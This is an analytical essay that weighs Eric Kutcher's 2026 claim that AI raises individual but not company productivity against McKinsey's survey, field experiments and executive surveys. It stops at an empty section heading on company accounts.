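# Eric Kutcher's claim that AI makes workers, but not yet companies, more productive

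## What did Eric Kutcher claim, and what evidence does McKinsey have for it?

On October 7, 2026, at the media day of the management consultancy McKinsey & Company, senior partner Eric Kutcher said that AI makes individual employees more productive. He said that companies have yet to see productivity gains of their own, except in software development.

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have bought AI tools for large parts of their office staff. At first these were mostly chatbots that draft and summarise text. More recently companies have added AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction. Many people who use these tools report that they get more done, but their employers may not be more productive as a result. A company that assumes it is more productive may cut staff it still needs or pay for tools that bring no return.

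McKinsey's *A human in the loop is critical* describes a McKinsey media day in the United States, held well before Kutcher's remark, at which the radio host David Brancaccio and several of the firm's leaders discussed what holds productivity back. By then, US labour productivity had grown by less than 1.4 percent a year for 15 years, compared with a long-run rate of 2.2 percent.

McKinsey's press page, *Media Relations Contacts*, lists a Business Insider article whose headline is a blunter version of Kutcher's claim, "McKinsey top exec: AI is making workers more productive. Not companies". The entry has no date and does not name the executive. Kutcher made an exception for software and hinted that the gains may still come, but the headline omits both points.

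Kutcher does seem to expect companies to gain eventually. Five days after the media day, Estrada (2026), in the Fortune article *McKinsey*, reported on research from the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, which estimates that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade. Estrada credits Kutcher and a colleague with one of the projections, that roughly 770,000 American workers a year may need to change occupation. If Kutcher expects change on that scale, his claim that companies have not gained yet is about timing.

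Kutcher's position gives his remark some weight. His McKinsey profile page, *Eric Kutcher*, lists him as senior partner and chair for North America, leading the firm in the United States and Canada. He was its chief financial officer from 2020 to 2024 and led its global technology, media and telecommunications practice for five years. *AI is about growth, not just productivity*, the page for his interview with How Leaders Lead, puts his experience advising companies at 28 years. He has therefore seen many large companies from the inside, but they are companies that hire McKinsey and may not be typical.

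He had also offered an explanation for the missing gains long before October. A McKinsey newsletter with a 2025 copyright notice quoted him as optimistic about the pace of adoption, because organisations were starting to realise that "I can't just insert this technology" and that they had to change how they operate. The newsletter also quoted him from a McKinsey podcast episode, *How the best CEOs are meeting the AI moment*, in which he described the task as "80 percent business transformation and 20 percent tech transformation". He expected the company of the future to have fewer layers of management, with people and AI agents sharing the work. His theme in the How Leaders Lead interview was that companies should use AI to grow, not only to do the same work with less effort.

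Kutcher's October remark closely fits this view. If a company cannot become more productive by adding a tool to its old ways of working, we would expect to find fast workers in unchanged companies, and someone who holds that view will readily see the pattern. Kutcher held it months before McKinsey published the survey figures that seem to support it, which is a reason to examine those figures on their own.

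Some of Kutcher's colleagues sound less sure than he does about software. Six days before the media day, his fellow senior partner Pralong (2026) asked in *McKinsey senior partner* whether coding is the AI success that chief executives think it is. In August, Relyea, Lunawat and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Beyond the copilot* that only a few software teams were seeing real impact.

### Productivity and profit

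People use "productivity" to mean several different quantities, and Kutcher's claim is hard to test without distinguishing them. A *task-level gain* is the time a person saves, or the extra output they produce, by using AI for a particular task. For example, an insurance clerk has a task-level gain if using a chatbot cuts the time it takes to draft a letter from 30 minutes to 20.

*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked, or per worker. Researchers usually measure output here as value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies, or as sales when value added is unavailable. *Company-level productivity* is labour productivity across all of a company's tasks and hours, including those that AI does not affect.

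*EBIT* stands for earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of operating profit. It is what remains of a company's sales after it has paid its running costs, including wages.

Company-level productivity and EBIT often rise together, but either can rise without the other. Suppose an invented firm that processes insurance claims has ten employees, who work 20,000 hours a year in total at $60 an hour. Each year the firm processes 10,000 claims, charges $200 for each, and spends $400,000 on rent, software and other purchases. The table, which omits depreciation, compares this firm with two versions of it after it adopts AI.

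| | Before AI | Faster staff, expensive AI | Lower-paid staff, cheap AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 20,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Sales | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Purchases, including AI | $400,000 | $520,000 | $420,000 |
| Wages | $1,200,000 | $1,080,000 | $1,080,000 |
| EBIT | $400,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Sales per hour | $100 | $111 | $100 |
| Value added per hour | $80 | $82 | $79 |

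With faster staff and expensive AI, the employees need 10 percent fewer hours for the same claims. The firm saves $120,000 in wages and spends the same amount on AI, so its EBIT does not move. It has still become more productive: value added per hour is up by almost 3 percent, and sales per hour by 11 percent. (A researcher with only the sales figures would report a gain four times as large, so the choice of measure matters too.)

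In the case with lower-paid staff and cheap AI, nobody works faster. The tool guides less experienced people through the claims, so the firm can replace those who leave with people who cost $54 an hour. EBIT rises by a quarter, and the finance chief could truthfully report that AI had raised profit. But productivity, measured as value added per hour, falls slightly, because the firm now buys a tool and processes no more claims per hour.

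Price competition can also keep a firm's earnings flat even when its workers process more claims per hour. If every firm in the trade buys the same tool and competes for the same customers, the firms may end up passing the benefit on to customers through lower fees.

### The August 2026 survey

The closest thing McKinsey has to published evidence for Kutcher's remark is its yearly survey on the use of AI, whose latest edition came out two months before he spoke. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) draws on an online questionnaire that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered between May 4 and June 8. Thirty-six percent of them said they worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The team weighted the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP to adjust for differences in response rates. The weighting doesn't adjust for industry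 or seniority, and respondents are unevenly spread across both. About three in ten respondents in the industry breakdown work in technology or professional services.

Eighty-nine percent of respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or manufacturing. Among organisations that use AI, 44 percent are scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38 percent a year earlier, and the rest are still piloting or experimenting with it.

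Eighty percent of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, which matches Kutcher's claim about individuals. Tinkoff and colleagues print the question for this figure, which asked people to think about their "use of AI tools at work" and mark "which of the following describe your experience". The options included both good and bad effects, such as "improves my productivity", "make better decisions" and "increases my mental fatigue". Half of the respondents marked better decisions.

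At the company level, 37 percent of respondents said that AI had contributed positively to their organisation's EBIT, almost the same share as in 2025. This figure is hard to interpret because McKinsey does not print the wording of the question. It is unclear whether respondents had to give an amount, what period they had in mind, and whether they could answer that they did not know.

A much smaller group, about 6 percent of respondents (92 people), reported a large effect, as in the year before. McKinsey calls their organisations *AI high performers* because they attribute at least 5 percent of their EBIT to AI and report significant value from it. These organisations differ most from the rest in how often they have redesigned their work around AI.

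Tinkoff and colleagues also asked about individual business functions. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, 41 percent said that it had cut the function's costs over the past year. The share was 38 percent for service operations, 37 percent for manufacturing and 33 percent for software engineering, which ranked in the middle of the eleven functions listed. On revenue, software engineering ranked third of the seven functions shown, behind marketing and sales and the development of products and services.

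### How far the survey supports the remark

Both headline percentages are shares of survey respondents, though they look like a comparison of people with companies. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, a Fortune article (Loran, 2026), compares 80 percent of employees with 37 percent of companies. Tinkoff himself, in a comment within the survey report, writes of 37 percent "of organizations". No one measured companies' output or checked the answers against their accounts.

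These respondents are also not typical employees. McKinsey asked about personal experience only among people who use AI in their own roles, a sample of 1,490. Of those, 654 held C-level posts, meaning chief executives, finance chiefs and their peers, and another 424 were executives or senior managers, for a combined 72 percent. Individual contributors, who manage nobody, numbered 195, or 13 percent. Counting the respondents who do not use AI at work as having gained nothing lowers the 80 percent to roughly 69 percent of everyone in the survey, before weighting.

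The sample's tilt towards senior staff probably had little effect on the productivity figure, since the share reporting a gain was between 76 and 81 percent at every rank. But it probably made negative effects look less common than they are. Forty-seven percent of midlevel managers and individual contributors reported at least one, such as stress or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31 percent of executives and senior managers.

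A larger weakness is that the question doesn't measure the size of the benefit. An executive who saves five minutes a week on email and a programmer who finishes twice as much work would give the same answer. People can also misjudge their own speed, because they notice how quickly a draft appears but may not count the time they later spend correcting it. So the 80 percent is decent evidence that most users in this sample feel some benefit, but without knowing how large it is, nobody can work out how much of it should show up in a company's results.

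The EBIT figure has a different problem because respondents have to estimate what their organisation's profit would have been without AI. Few people are in a position to know this, since even a finance chief sees only the profit the company made. Tinkoff and colleagues found that high performers were twice as likely as others to have defined processes for measuring what their AI projects achieve. Even if every high performer had such processes, only about half of the other respondents' organisations would, and the true share may be well below that. Some of the 63 percent who did not report a positive effect may therefore work for companies that profited from AI without measuring it. Other respondents could just as easily overstate the effect, because an executive who has championed an AI programme has reason to believe that it raised profit.

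The two questions also set very different standards. Any improvement in one person's work counts towards the 80 percent. To count towards the 37 percent, improvements across an organisation have to add up to more than it spends on AI, and someone has to notice the effect on profit. One in five respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, and 28 percent said that AI took more than a tenth of the budget for information and communication technology. Michael Chui, one of the survey's authors, says that the price per token (the unit of text by which AI providers charge) has fallen, but companies' use of tokens has risen even faster.

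EBIT measures profit rather than productivity, so even accurate survey answers would not show whether companies had become more productive. In the invented claims firm with faster staff and expensive AI, all ten employees could truthfully say that AI had made them more productive, and the finance chief that it had added nothing to EBIT, even though the company's productivity had risen. The gap between 80 and 37 percent is therefore consistent with Kutcher's claim, but also with the opposite possibility, that companies are becoming more productive and the financial gains are going to AI providers, customers or their own staff.

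Separating these possibilities would require figures for output and hours across whole companies, before and after they adopted AI, and the survey has neither. It has only limited data on employment. Fourteen percent of respondents at AI-using organisations said that AI had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, and about two-thirds reported little or no change. If a company's staff stays the same size and works the same hours, its productivity can rise only if its output does. The reported revenue gains in marketing and product development suggest that some companies' output did rise, but these are also impressions, and revenue can rise for many reasons unrelated to AI.

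McKinsey stresses that the share of respondents reporting a profit from AI has stayed at 37 percent, although more organisations are scaling it than a year ago. This fits the idea that adoption alone achieves little, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Even with two random samples of this size, chance could hide a change of about three percentage points, and people who choose to fill in an online questionnaire about AI are not a random sample. The share would also stay flat if the companies that already profited from AI were profiting more each year, because each is counted once however much it profits. The share of high performers stayed flat too, at 6 percent, which is evidence against dramatic growth of that kind but not against modest growth. And an organisation that began to scale its AI tools in the winter had little time to show a profit by May.

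Taken literally, Kutcher's remark also goes further than the survey. He said that companies outside software have yet to see gains, but 37 percent of respondents report some company-wide effect on profit. A more faithful summary would be that such effects are in the minority and mostly small. The 37 percent also includes technology firms, so it doesn't show how common these effects are outside software. Tinkoff and colleagues do separate software engineering from other functions when they report savings from AI, and more respondents reported savings in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing. But costs don't measure a function's productivity, just as EBIT doesn't measure a company's, and a team of programmers that produced twice as much at the same cost would show no savings. Still, the survey alone gives no reason to think that software is the exception.

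The survey is fair support for Kutcher's claim about individuals if he means only that most users notice some benefit. For companies, it shows that executives rarely see an effect of AI on profits, which is different from his claim that companies are not yet more productive. It provides almost no support for the exception he makes for software.

### McKinsey's interest in the answer

McKinsey earns money from the reading of these numbers in which AI tools help individuals but a company gains only after it changes how it works, because a client in that position may hire a consultant. If the tools raised a company's productivity by themselves, the client could simply buy them from a software vendor. McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI* presents the survey according to the first reading. It opens with the gap between 80 and 37 percent, which Tinkoff proposes to close through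 *workflow redesign*, meaning changing the steps, roles and decision rights of a process instead of adding AI to the existing steps. "Giving an employee an AI tool can make an existing task faster," he says, whereas a redesigned workflow can change the economics of the whole process.

The firm also sells that service in software, the one field in which Kutcher thinks companies already gain. McKinsey announced a partnership with Cursor, whose AI coding tool is popular with programmers, and offers to combine the tool with its own work on clients' operating models. Senior partner Martin Harrysson says in the announcement that Cursor speeds up the individual developer, but "the larger opportunity is to reshape how the entire enterprise builds software". Harrysson also co-wrote *Beyond the copilot*, the August article which says that few software teams see real impact and that the key is to redesign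 the whole system of product development.

Kutcher is involved in this too. In a talk reported by Columbia Business School, he described taking senior partners to visit young AI companies in Silicon Valley, then having them write letters to clients with a new vision of the clients' future. According to his profile, he also oversaw, as finance chief, a major change in how the firm aligns its fees with the impact of its work. Fees that depend on results give McKinsey a reason to care whether a client's transformation succeeds, but also a bigger stake in persuading the client to begin one.

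McKinsey's interest doesn't make the figures false, and is a reason to doubt mostly its conclusions, much less its counts of survey answers. The firm deserves little credit for candour in publishing the flat 37 percent. That number is awkward for a firm that has advised companies on AI for years, but it also gives clients a reason to hire help. Other parts of the report are better signs of good faith. Tinkoff and colleagues point out that last year's respondents were badly wrong about jobs: 32 percent had expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, and 14 percent then reported that it had. They print the number of respondents under almost every chart. They also note that they changed the questions about costs and revenue in single functions this year, which warns readers against comparing those results with earlier editions.

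McKinsey's evidence is also stronger because the survey has tracked companies' use of AI since 2017. Even if a bias makes each year's figures unreliable, the survey can still show a change in direction as long as the bias is stable. To check its year-to-year comparisons, McKinsey looked separately at the 552 people who completed the questionnaire in both 2025 and 2026, and found the same pattern as in the full sample.

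McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox*, an article on the British economy, cites controlled studies in which software developers, call-centre agents and mid-level professionals got more done with AI than without it. The researchers measured completed tasks, resolved customer issues and time spent, so their results don't depend on how productive the workers felt or on McKinsey's commercial interests.

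## How much more productive does AI make individual workers?

Some of economists' best measurements of how AI affects a worker's productivity come from customer support, because contact centres already record how long each chat lasts and whether it solved the problem. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answer technical questions for a large American software company. From late 2020, the company gave some of them an AI assistant that suggests replies during the chat. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour.

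Their chats became 8.5 percent shorter, from an average of 43 minutes, and they also handled more customers at the same time. The share of issues they resolved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed, so on average they worked faster without giving worse service.

Managers, rather than chance, decided which agents to train on the tool first, and they picked agents who were already resolving more issues than the rest, so the difference in results can't all be put down to the tool. Adjusting only for month and location gives a gain of 24 percent. Comparing each agent with their own earlier record and allowing for growing experience reduces it to 15 percent. The company also ran a randomised pilot, which also found a gain but covered only about 50 agents.

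At Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, the gain was much smaller. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,940 support agents, all in their first year. The trial ran for four weeks in early 2024 and tested an assistant that used Alibaba's own Qwen models. Access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1 percent, or about six seconds. Agents ignored its suggestions in almost four out of five chats, but the researchers estimate that even using them in every chat would shorten chats by only 4.2 percent.

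The two assistants probably had such different effects because they helped with different amounts of the job. The software company's agents spent most of each chat working out what was wrong, and their assistant could help throughout. Alibaba's assistant drafts only a diagnosis and a first proposal. Alibaba's chats last almost eight minutes on average, but agents need only about 36 seconds to identify the customer's issue, and they may then have to wait for a seller or another system to approve the solution. Even an instant diagnosis would have shortened the chat by only about 8 percent.

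Alibaba's customers gave slightly better ratings to agents who had the assistant. But 38 percent of customers came back within three days with the same issue, and the assistant did not measurably change that rate. The company's rules on what an agent may offer had not changed, so a faster and friendlier chat often ended with the same solution.

### Writing, product ideas and advertising

Productivity gains tend to be larger in experiments on a single task. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, people using an early version of ChatGPT finished professional writing tasks in 40 percent less time, and the quality of their writing rose by 18 percent, according to *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025).

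*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, where 791 professionals spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Experts then scored the quality of each proposal without knowing how it was produced. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than individuals without it, enough to move a middling proposal above roughly 64 percent of those from individuals without AI. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without it, so one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. PYMNTS's *How Generative AI Affects Teamwork at Companies*, a trade-press summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that individuals with AI took 16.4 percent less time than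 those without it.

The experiment probably overstates the tool's benefit a little. People with AI submitted proposals averaging almost 900 words, compared with about 380 for those who worked alone without it, and the judges may have rewarded length. The AI groups had also received an extra hour of training in using the tool for this kind of work. A good proposal is only the first step towards a product, so the scores do not measure how much more a Procter & Gamble employee achieves in a year.

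Ju and Aral tested something closer to an AI agent. In October 2024 they recruited 2,234 Americans online and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each participant worked with either another person or an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could write text, choose images and send messages on its own. Teams with an agent made 50 percent more advertisements per worker than teams of two people. Independent raters preferred their text but liked their images less. When the researchers ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, the two groups' advertisements did about equally well overall.

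Everyone in the experiment worked with either another person or an AI agent, so the 50 percent doesn't measure how much AI adds to someone who works alone. People in human pairs had to agree on each advertisement before they submitted it, and they spent more of their messages on building rapport. Part of the gain is therefore the time a person saves by not working with a colleague. The figure is also per worker, so one person with the agent made only about three-quarters as many advertisements as two people together.

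Researchers have measured AI's effect on other kinds of office work less often. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), which describes a randomised trial of an AI design tool, notes that designers often cite saved time as a reason to use AI, but that few researchers have measured how much time it saves them on everyday tasks.

### From one task to a working week

AI can greatly speed up one task but save little of a worker's week, because most jobs consist of many tasks. If a task takes a share *s* of a worker's hours, and AI cuts the time spent on it by a fraction *c*, the worker saves *s* × *c* of all hours. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and spends five of them writing reports. If AI cuts that time by 40 percent, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, it saves two hours, or 5 percent of the week. Even a tool that wrote the reports instantly would save only five hours.

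*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring a whole week of work than most experiments have. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms ran a randomised trial with 7,137 workers in many occupations. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Copilot was in its first year of release, and the models behind such tools were much weaker than today's. The researchers tracked the workers through the software's logs rather than relying on workers' memories.

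Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. That average includes people who rarely opened the tool, so it is the better guide to what an employer gets for each licence. The researchers estimate that workers who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, almost a third of the time they had spent on email. These savings are about 3 and 9 percent of a 40-hour week.

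*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, reports that workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster, so they were not simply neglecting their inboxes. Regular users may also have finished their documents 5 to 25 percent sooner, though the evidence is weaker. Time spent in meetings did not change on average, but it fell significantly in some firms and rose significantly in just as many others.

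Dillon and colleagues could measure how people spent their time but not how much work they got done. Regular Copilot users did not write significantly more documents, but if they put the hours they saved on email into other useful work, that work might not appear in the logs. Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the paper's four authors, although the paper reports the lack of an effect on meetings as plainly as the savings on email.

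Surveys about the whole week give similar averages. Respondents who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Across all workers, including those who had not used AI, the average reduction was 1.4 percent. But about half of users reported savings near zero, a small group reported savings of more than 20 percent, and a few said AI had made them slower.

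### The Danish records

Denmark has the most detailed data on what happens to workers who use AI chatbots. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations where chatbots should help most, such as accountants, teachers, journalists, office clerks and software developers. In the latest round, in late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of each person's monthly earnings and hours.

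An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models* (2025), put the average time saving at 3 percent. But where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a company version and trained their staff, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, over a tenth of a normal working day.

None of this appeared in earnings or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Two years after the launch, the two groups' earnings and recorded hours had changed by almost the same amount, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent on either. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same for daily users and for users who reported large benefits.

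The Danish workers may still have got more done, because these records don't show whether someone does more work in the same hours for the same salary. Even if employers had passed on a third of a 3 percent productivity gain as higher pay, earnings would have risen by 1 percent, which is too little for the latest version of the study to detect with confidence. The researchers also had no company accounts later than 2022, so they could not check output directly. The records are evidence against very large gains, because if chatbots had made people 20 or 30 percent more productive, at least some of them would probably have earned more or worked less within two years.

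### Felt and measured gains

Both the Danish 3 percent and the 3.8 percent in the 2026 survey are workers' own estimates, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In an experiment with simple tasks reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds. They were most wrong about how long the tasks would take with AI. They expected 43 seconds, but the tasks took 86. Experience did not correct the error, and participants who had already done a task with AI were more inclined to believe that AI was faster.

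*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) proposes that people may be mistaking less effort for less time, since a task can take a long time with AI and still feel effortless. In the same experiment, AI did reduce the effort that participants reported, though by less than they had predicted. A worker who says that AI helps may therefore be right that it makes the job easier but wrong about how much time it saves.

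Those participants were guessing in advance. Surveys ask people to look back, which can be just as unreliable. In a trial by the research group METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, when it had slowed them down.

*Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) reports that system administrators, who keep an organisation's computers running, described dramatic savings from AI but also did a good deal of unseen work to make its output usable. Once they were used to working with AI, they judged their manual work against the faster pace and found it slow. Someone in that position who says that AI has improved their productivity may be comparing their current pace with an unaided pace that they remember as slower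 than it was.

Workers sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI wrote better proposals on average but were 9 percentage points less likely than the control group to expect a place in the top tenth. A survey about saved time would also miss their gain if they did better work in the same amount of time.

Survey answers are therefore better evidence that AI makes work feel easier than that it makes people faster. That includes the answers of the 80 percent of McKinsey's respondents who said AI had improved their productivity. The estimates that AI saves 3 to 4 percent of working time are stronger evidence of speed, because Microsoft's logs, which don't depend on workers' impressions, show a saving on email of about the same size.

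### Who gains least, and on which tasks

In customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped less skilled agents most, increasing the number of issues they resolved per hour by 30 percent. Agents with two months' experience who used it did as well as unaided colleagues with more than six months'. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little. The developers had trained the assistant to give extra weight to top performers' chats, so it gave novices advice based on the best agents' work, most of which the best agents already knew. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before getting it.

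The best agents at Alibaba did worse with AI. Among the fifth of agents with the highest customer ratings before the trial, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more customers came back with the same issue. Ratings for the lowest-rated fifth rose by 0.81 points. Both effects are much larger than the average effect of 0.04 points for all agents, so their direction is more reliable than their size. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted the routines of the best agents, who handle several chats at once and spent longer away from each customer when they used it.

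Translation shows the same pattern. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested 13 language models with 300 professional translators and found gains four times larger for the less skilled. But the pattern did not appear at Procter & Gamble, where people working alone with AI gained 0.43 standard deviations if they regularly developed new products and 0.32 if they rarely did. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the specialists had less to gain.

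Skill at using AI also matters. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Those with the model did better on average. Their ability to question the model and check its answers predicted who would benefit, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Participants who were poor at questioning and checking gained little, and some may have done worse than they would have without AI.

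Some tasks are poorly suited to AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a problem chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, and those who used the model were 19 percent less likely to solve it correctly, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). A newer model might well solve the same problem, but workers will still run into tasks that are too hard for whichever model they have. People using AI may also be worse at choosing between ideas. At Procter & Gamble, pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37 percent for people with AI, though the AI users' ideas were good enough that they still came out ahead. On very simple tasks, there is little time to save.

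### The gain over all of a worker's hours

The best estimate is that the average office worker who uses AI saves 3 to 4 percent of their working time, which raises output per hour by slightly more than that if the time goes into equally productive work. The Danish survey, the 2026 survey and the logs from the Copilot trial all give similar figures. Gains for particular groups range from about 1 percent, for Alibaba agents who had access to an assistant but mostly ignored it, to 15 percent, for the software company's support agents, whose tool helped with nearly the whole job. Regular Copilot users gain about 9 percent. Some individuals gain far more, and others lose time.

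Experiments with thousands of people in several occupations have consistently shown that AI speeds up many suitable tasks. The figure for the gain over a whole work week is much less certain, because it comes from workers' own estimates and from one trial that measured time spent on email but not output. Most of the evidence concerns tools from 2023 and 2024.

Better models should raise the figure. Merali found that translators worked 12.3 percent faster for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. If that continued to hold, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would make them about a quarter faster. Translators also do other work, so their gain over a whole week would be smaller. AI agents could make a bigger difference because they can take over more of a worker's tasks instead of only speeding up a few.

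Researchers have begun to test agents inside large companies. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial that a Harvard Business School team registered for February 2026, compares agents built with employees' local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and the standard Copilot. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, due to run until July 2027, employees of a consulting firm train agents on their own expertise. That trial varies the rewards for creating an agent, so its results may show more about what persuades people to build agents than about how much time agents save. For now, 3 to 4 percent is a reasonable estimate for people who use chatbots and writing assistants, but it is probably too low for those who can hand whole tasks to a current agent.

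## Have companies outside software really seen no gains?

Even if workers who use AI each save 3 to 4 percent of their working time, their companies will gain less, because many employees do not use it. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, cites a tracker's estimate that 41 percent of American workers use generative AI at work. If 41 percent of a company's staff each save 3 to 4 percent of their time, the company saves 1.2 to 1.6 percent of its hours. Its labour productivity rises by about as much if staff spend the saved time on equally productive work.

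A gain of that size is hard to see. The invented claims firm from earlier handles 10,000 claims a year, so a gain of 1.4 percent would let the same staff handle about 140 more, or fewer than three a week. One new client could bring in that many claims. So when Kutcher says that companies' gains have yet to be seen, he could mean that there are none, or that they exist but nobody can detect them.

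### What executives report

In a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 89 percent said AI had made no difference to their company's sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported effect was a gain of 0.29 percent. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and the results appear in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

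This is a better sample than McKinsey's. Central banks run three of the four surveys and recruit companies of different sizes from across the economy. In the American and British surveys, the sales and employment growth that executives report closely follows the national statistics.

The 89 percent includes companies that do not use AI, which made up 31 percent of all companies surveyed. If all the reported effects came from companies that use AI, about one in six of those companies noticed a change. Executives may also overlook small gains. They chose from five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a small gain as 2.5 percent, a large one as 7.5 percent and "no impact" as zero. If every company that uses AI but reported no impact had in fact gained 1 percent, the average would be about 0.9 percent, three times the published figure.

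The executives reported very small gains outside software. In Britain, the average effect was positive in every industry. It was 0.5 percent in professional and scientific services, compared with 0.8 percent in information and communications, which includes software.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the following three years, and the American executives expected 2.3 percent. So the gain they predicted by the end of 2028 was roughly what workers' time savings imply for today. Sixty percent still expected no effect.

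American finance chiefs gave higher figures in the same winter. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, most of them chief financial officers, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Asked directly, the executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 percent in 2025. They also estimated how much AI had changed their company's revenue and number of employees. Subtracting the change in employees from the change in revenue gives a gain of only 0.6 percent.

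Companies outside software also saw that smaller gain. It was about 0.8 percent in finance and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services such as retail. Among companies that had invested in AI, it ranged from 0.8 to 1.5 percent depending on the sector, which is close to the gain expected from workers' time savings.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between 1.8 and 0.6 percent reflects both better quality and improvements that have not yet brought in revenue. The executives expected revenue to catch up, and their forecasts for 2026 imply a gain of 1.8 percent. But they may also overrate AI when asked about productivity directly, much as workers overrate the time it saves them. Both figures depend on the executives' own judgement of what AI caused, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

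The finance chiefs' figure of 1.8 percent for a single year is also about six times what the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported for three years. The mix of companies doesn't seem to explain the difference, because weighting the finance chiefs' answers to match the American economy lowers their figure only to 1.7 percent. The wording of the questions and the answer choices probably matter more, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one percentage from executives.

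PwC (2026), another consultancy, asked 4,454 chief executives about costs and revenue instead of productivity. According to TechSpot, 56 percent reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) highlights the 12 percent who reported both. That leaves about a third who reported only one. AI had lowered costs for 26 percent and raised them for 22 percent.

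In PwC's survey, 44 percent of respondents reported higher revenue or lower costs from AI. In McKinsey's, 37 percent reported a benefit to profit, and in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about one in ten reported a gain in sales per employee. That last survey included many small firms and companies that don't use AI. Someone could therefore cite one survey to argue that AI benefits companies financially and another to argue that it doesn't.

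The most quoted figure of this kind has much less evidence behind it. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from the NANDA research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, states that 95 percent of organisations get "zero return" on generative AI. Its researchers examined more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, according to PPC Land. None of these is a random sample of companies. If the figure refers to the 52 organisations, the successful 5 percent would be two or three of them.

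BigDATAwire criticises the report for barely explaining how the researchers arrived at 95 percent. It also objects that they counted a pilot as a failure if it brought some benefit but no sustained rise in profit. It notes the research project's ties to companies that develop technology for AI agents. The report may be right that few early projects had a visible effect on profits, but it can't show that 95 percent of companies gained nothing.

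### How many companies use AI

A company that barely uses AI can't have gained much from it, and estimates of how many companies use it vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues put the share at 69 percent, counting any company that uses at least one technology from a list that includes robotics and image processing. In their surveys, 41 percent use language models to write text. The US Census Bureau's survey found that 18 percent of American businesses used AI in December 2025. Yotzov and colleagues' figure is higher partly because they mostly weight answers by number of employees, and large companies are more likely to use AI.

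Many of the companies that use AI use it lightly. The executives in the four-country survey spent an average of 1.5 hours a week using it themselves. Only 11 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index had integrated AI deeply into their business processes, according to a study summarised in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on companies' use of AI. Some of the gains are therefore missing because companies have not yet done much with the technology.

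### Evidence from company accounts

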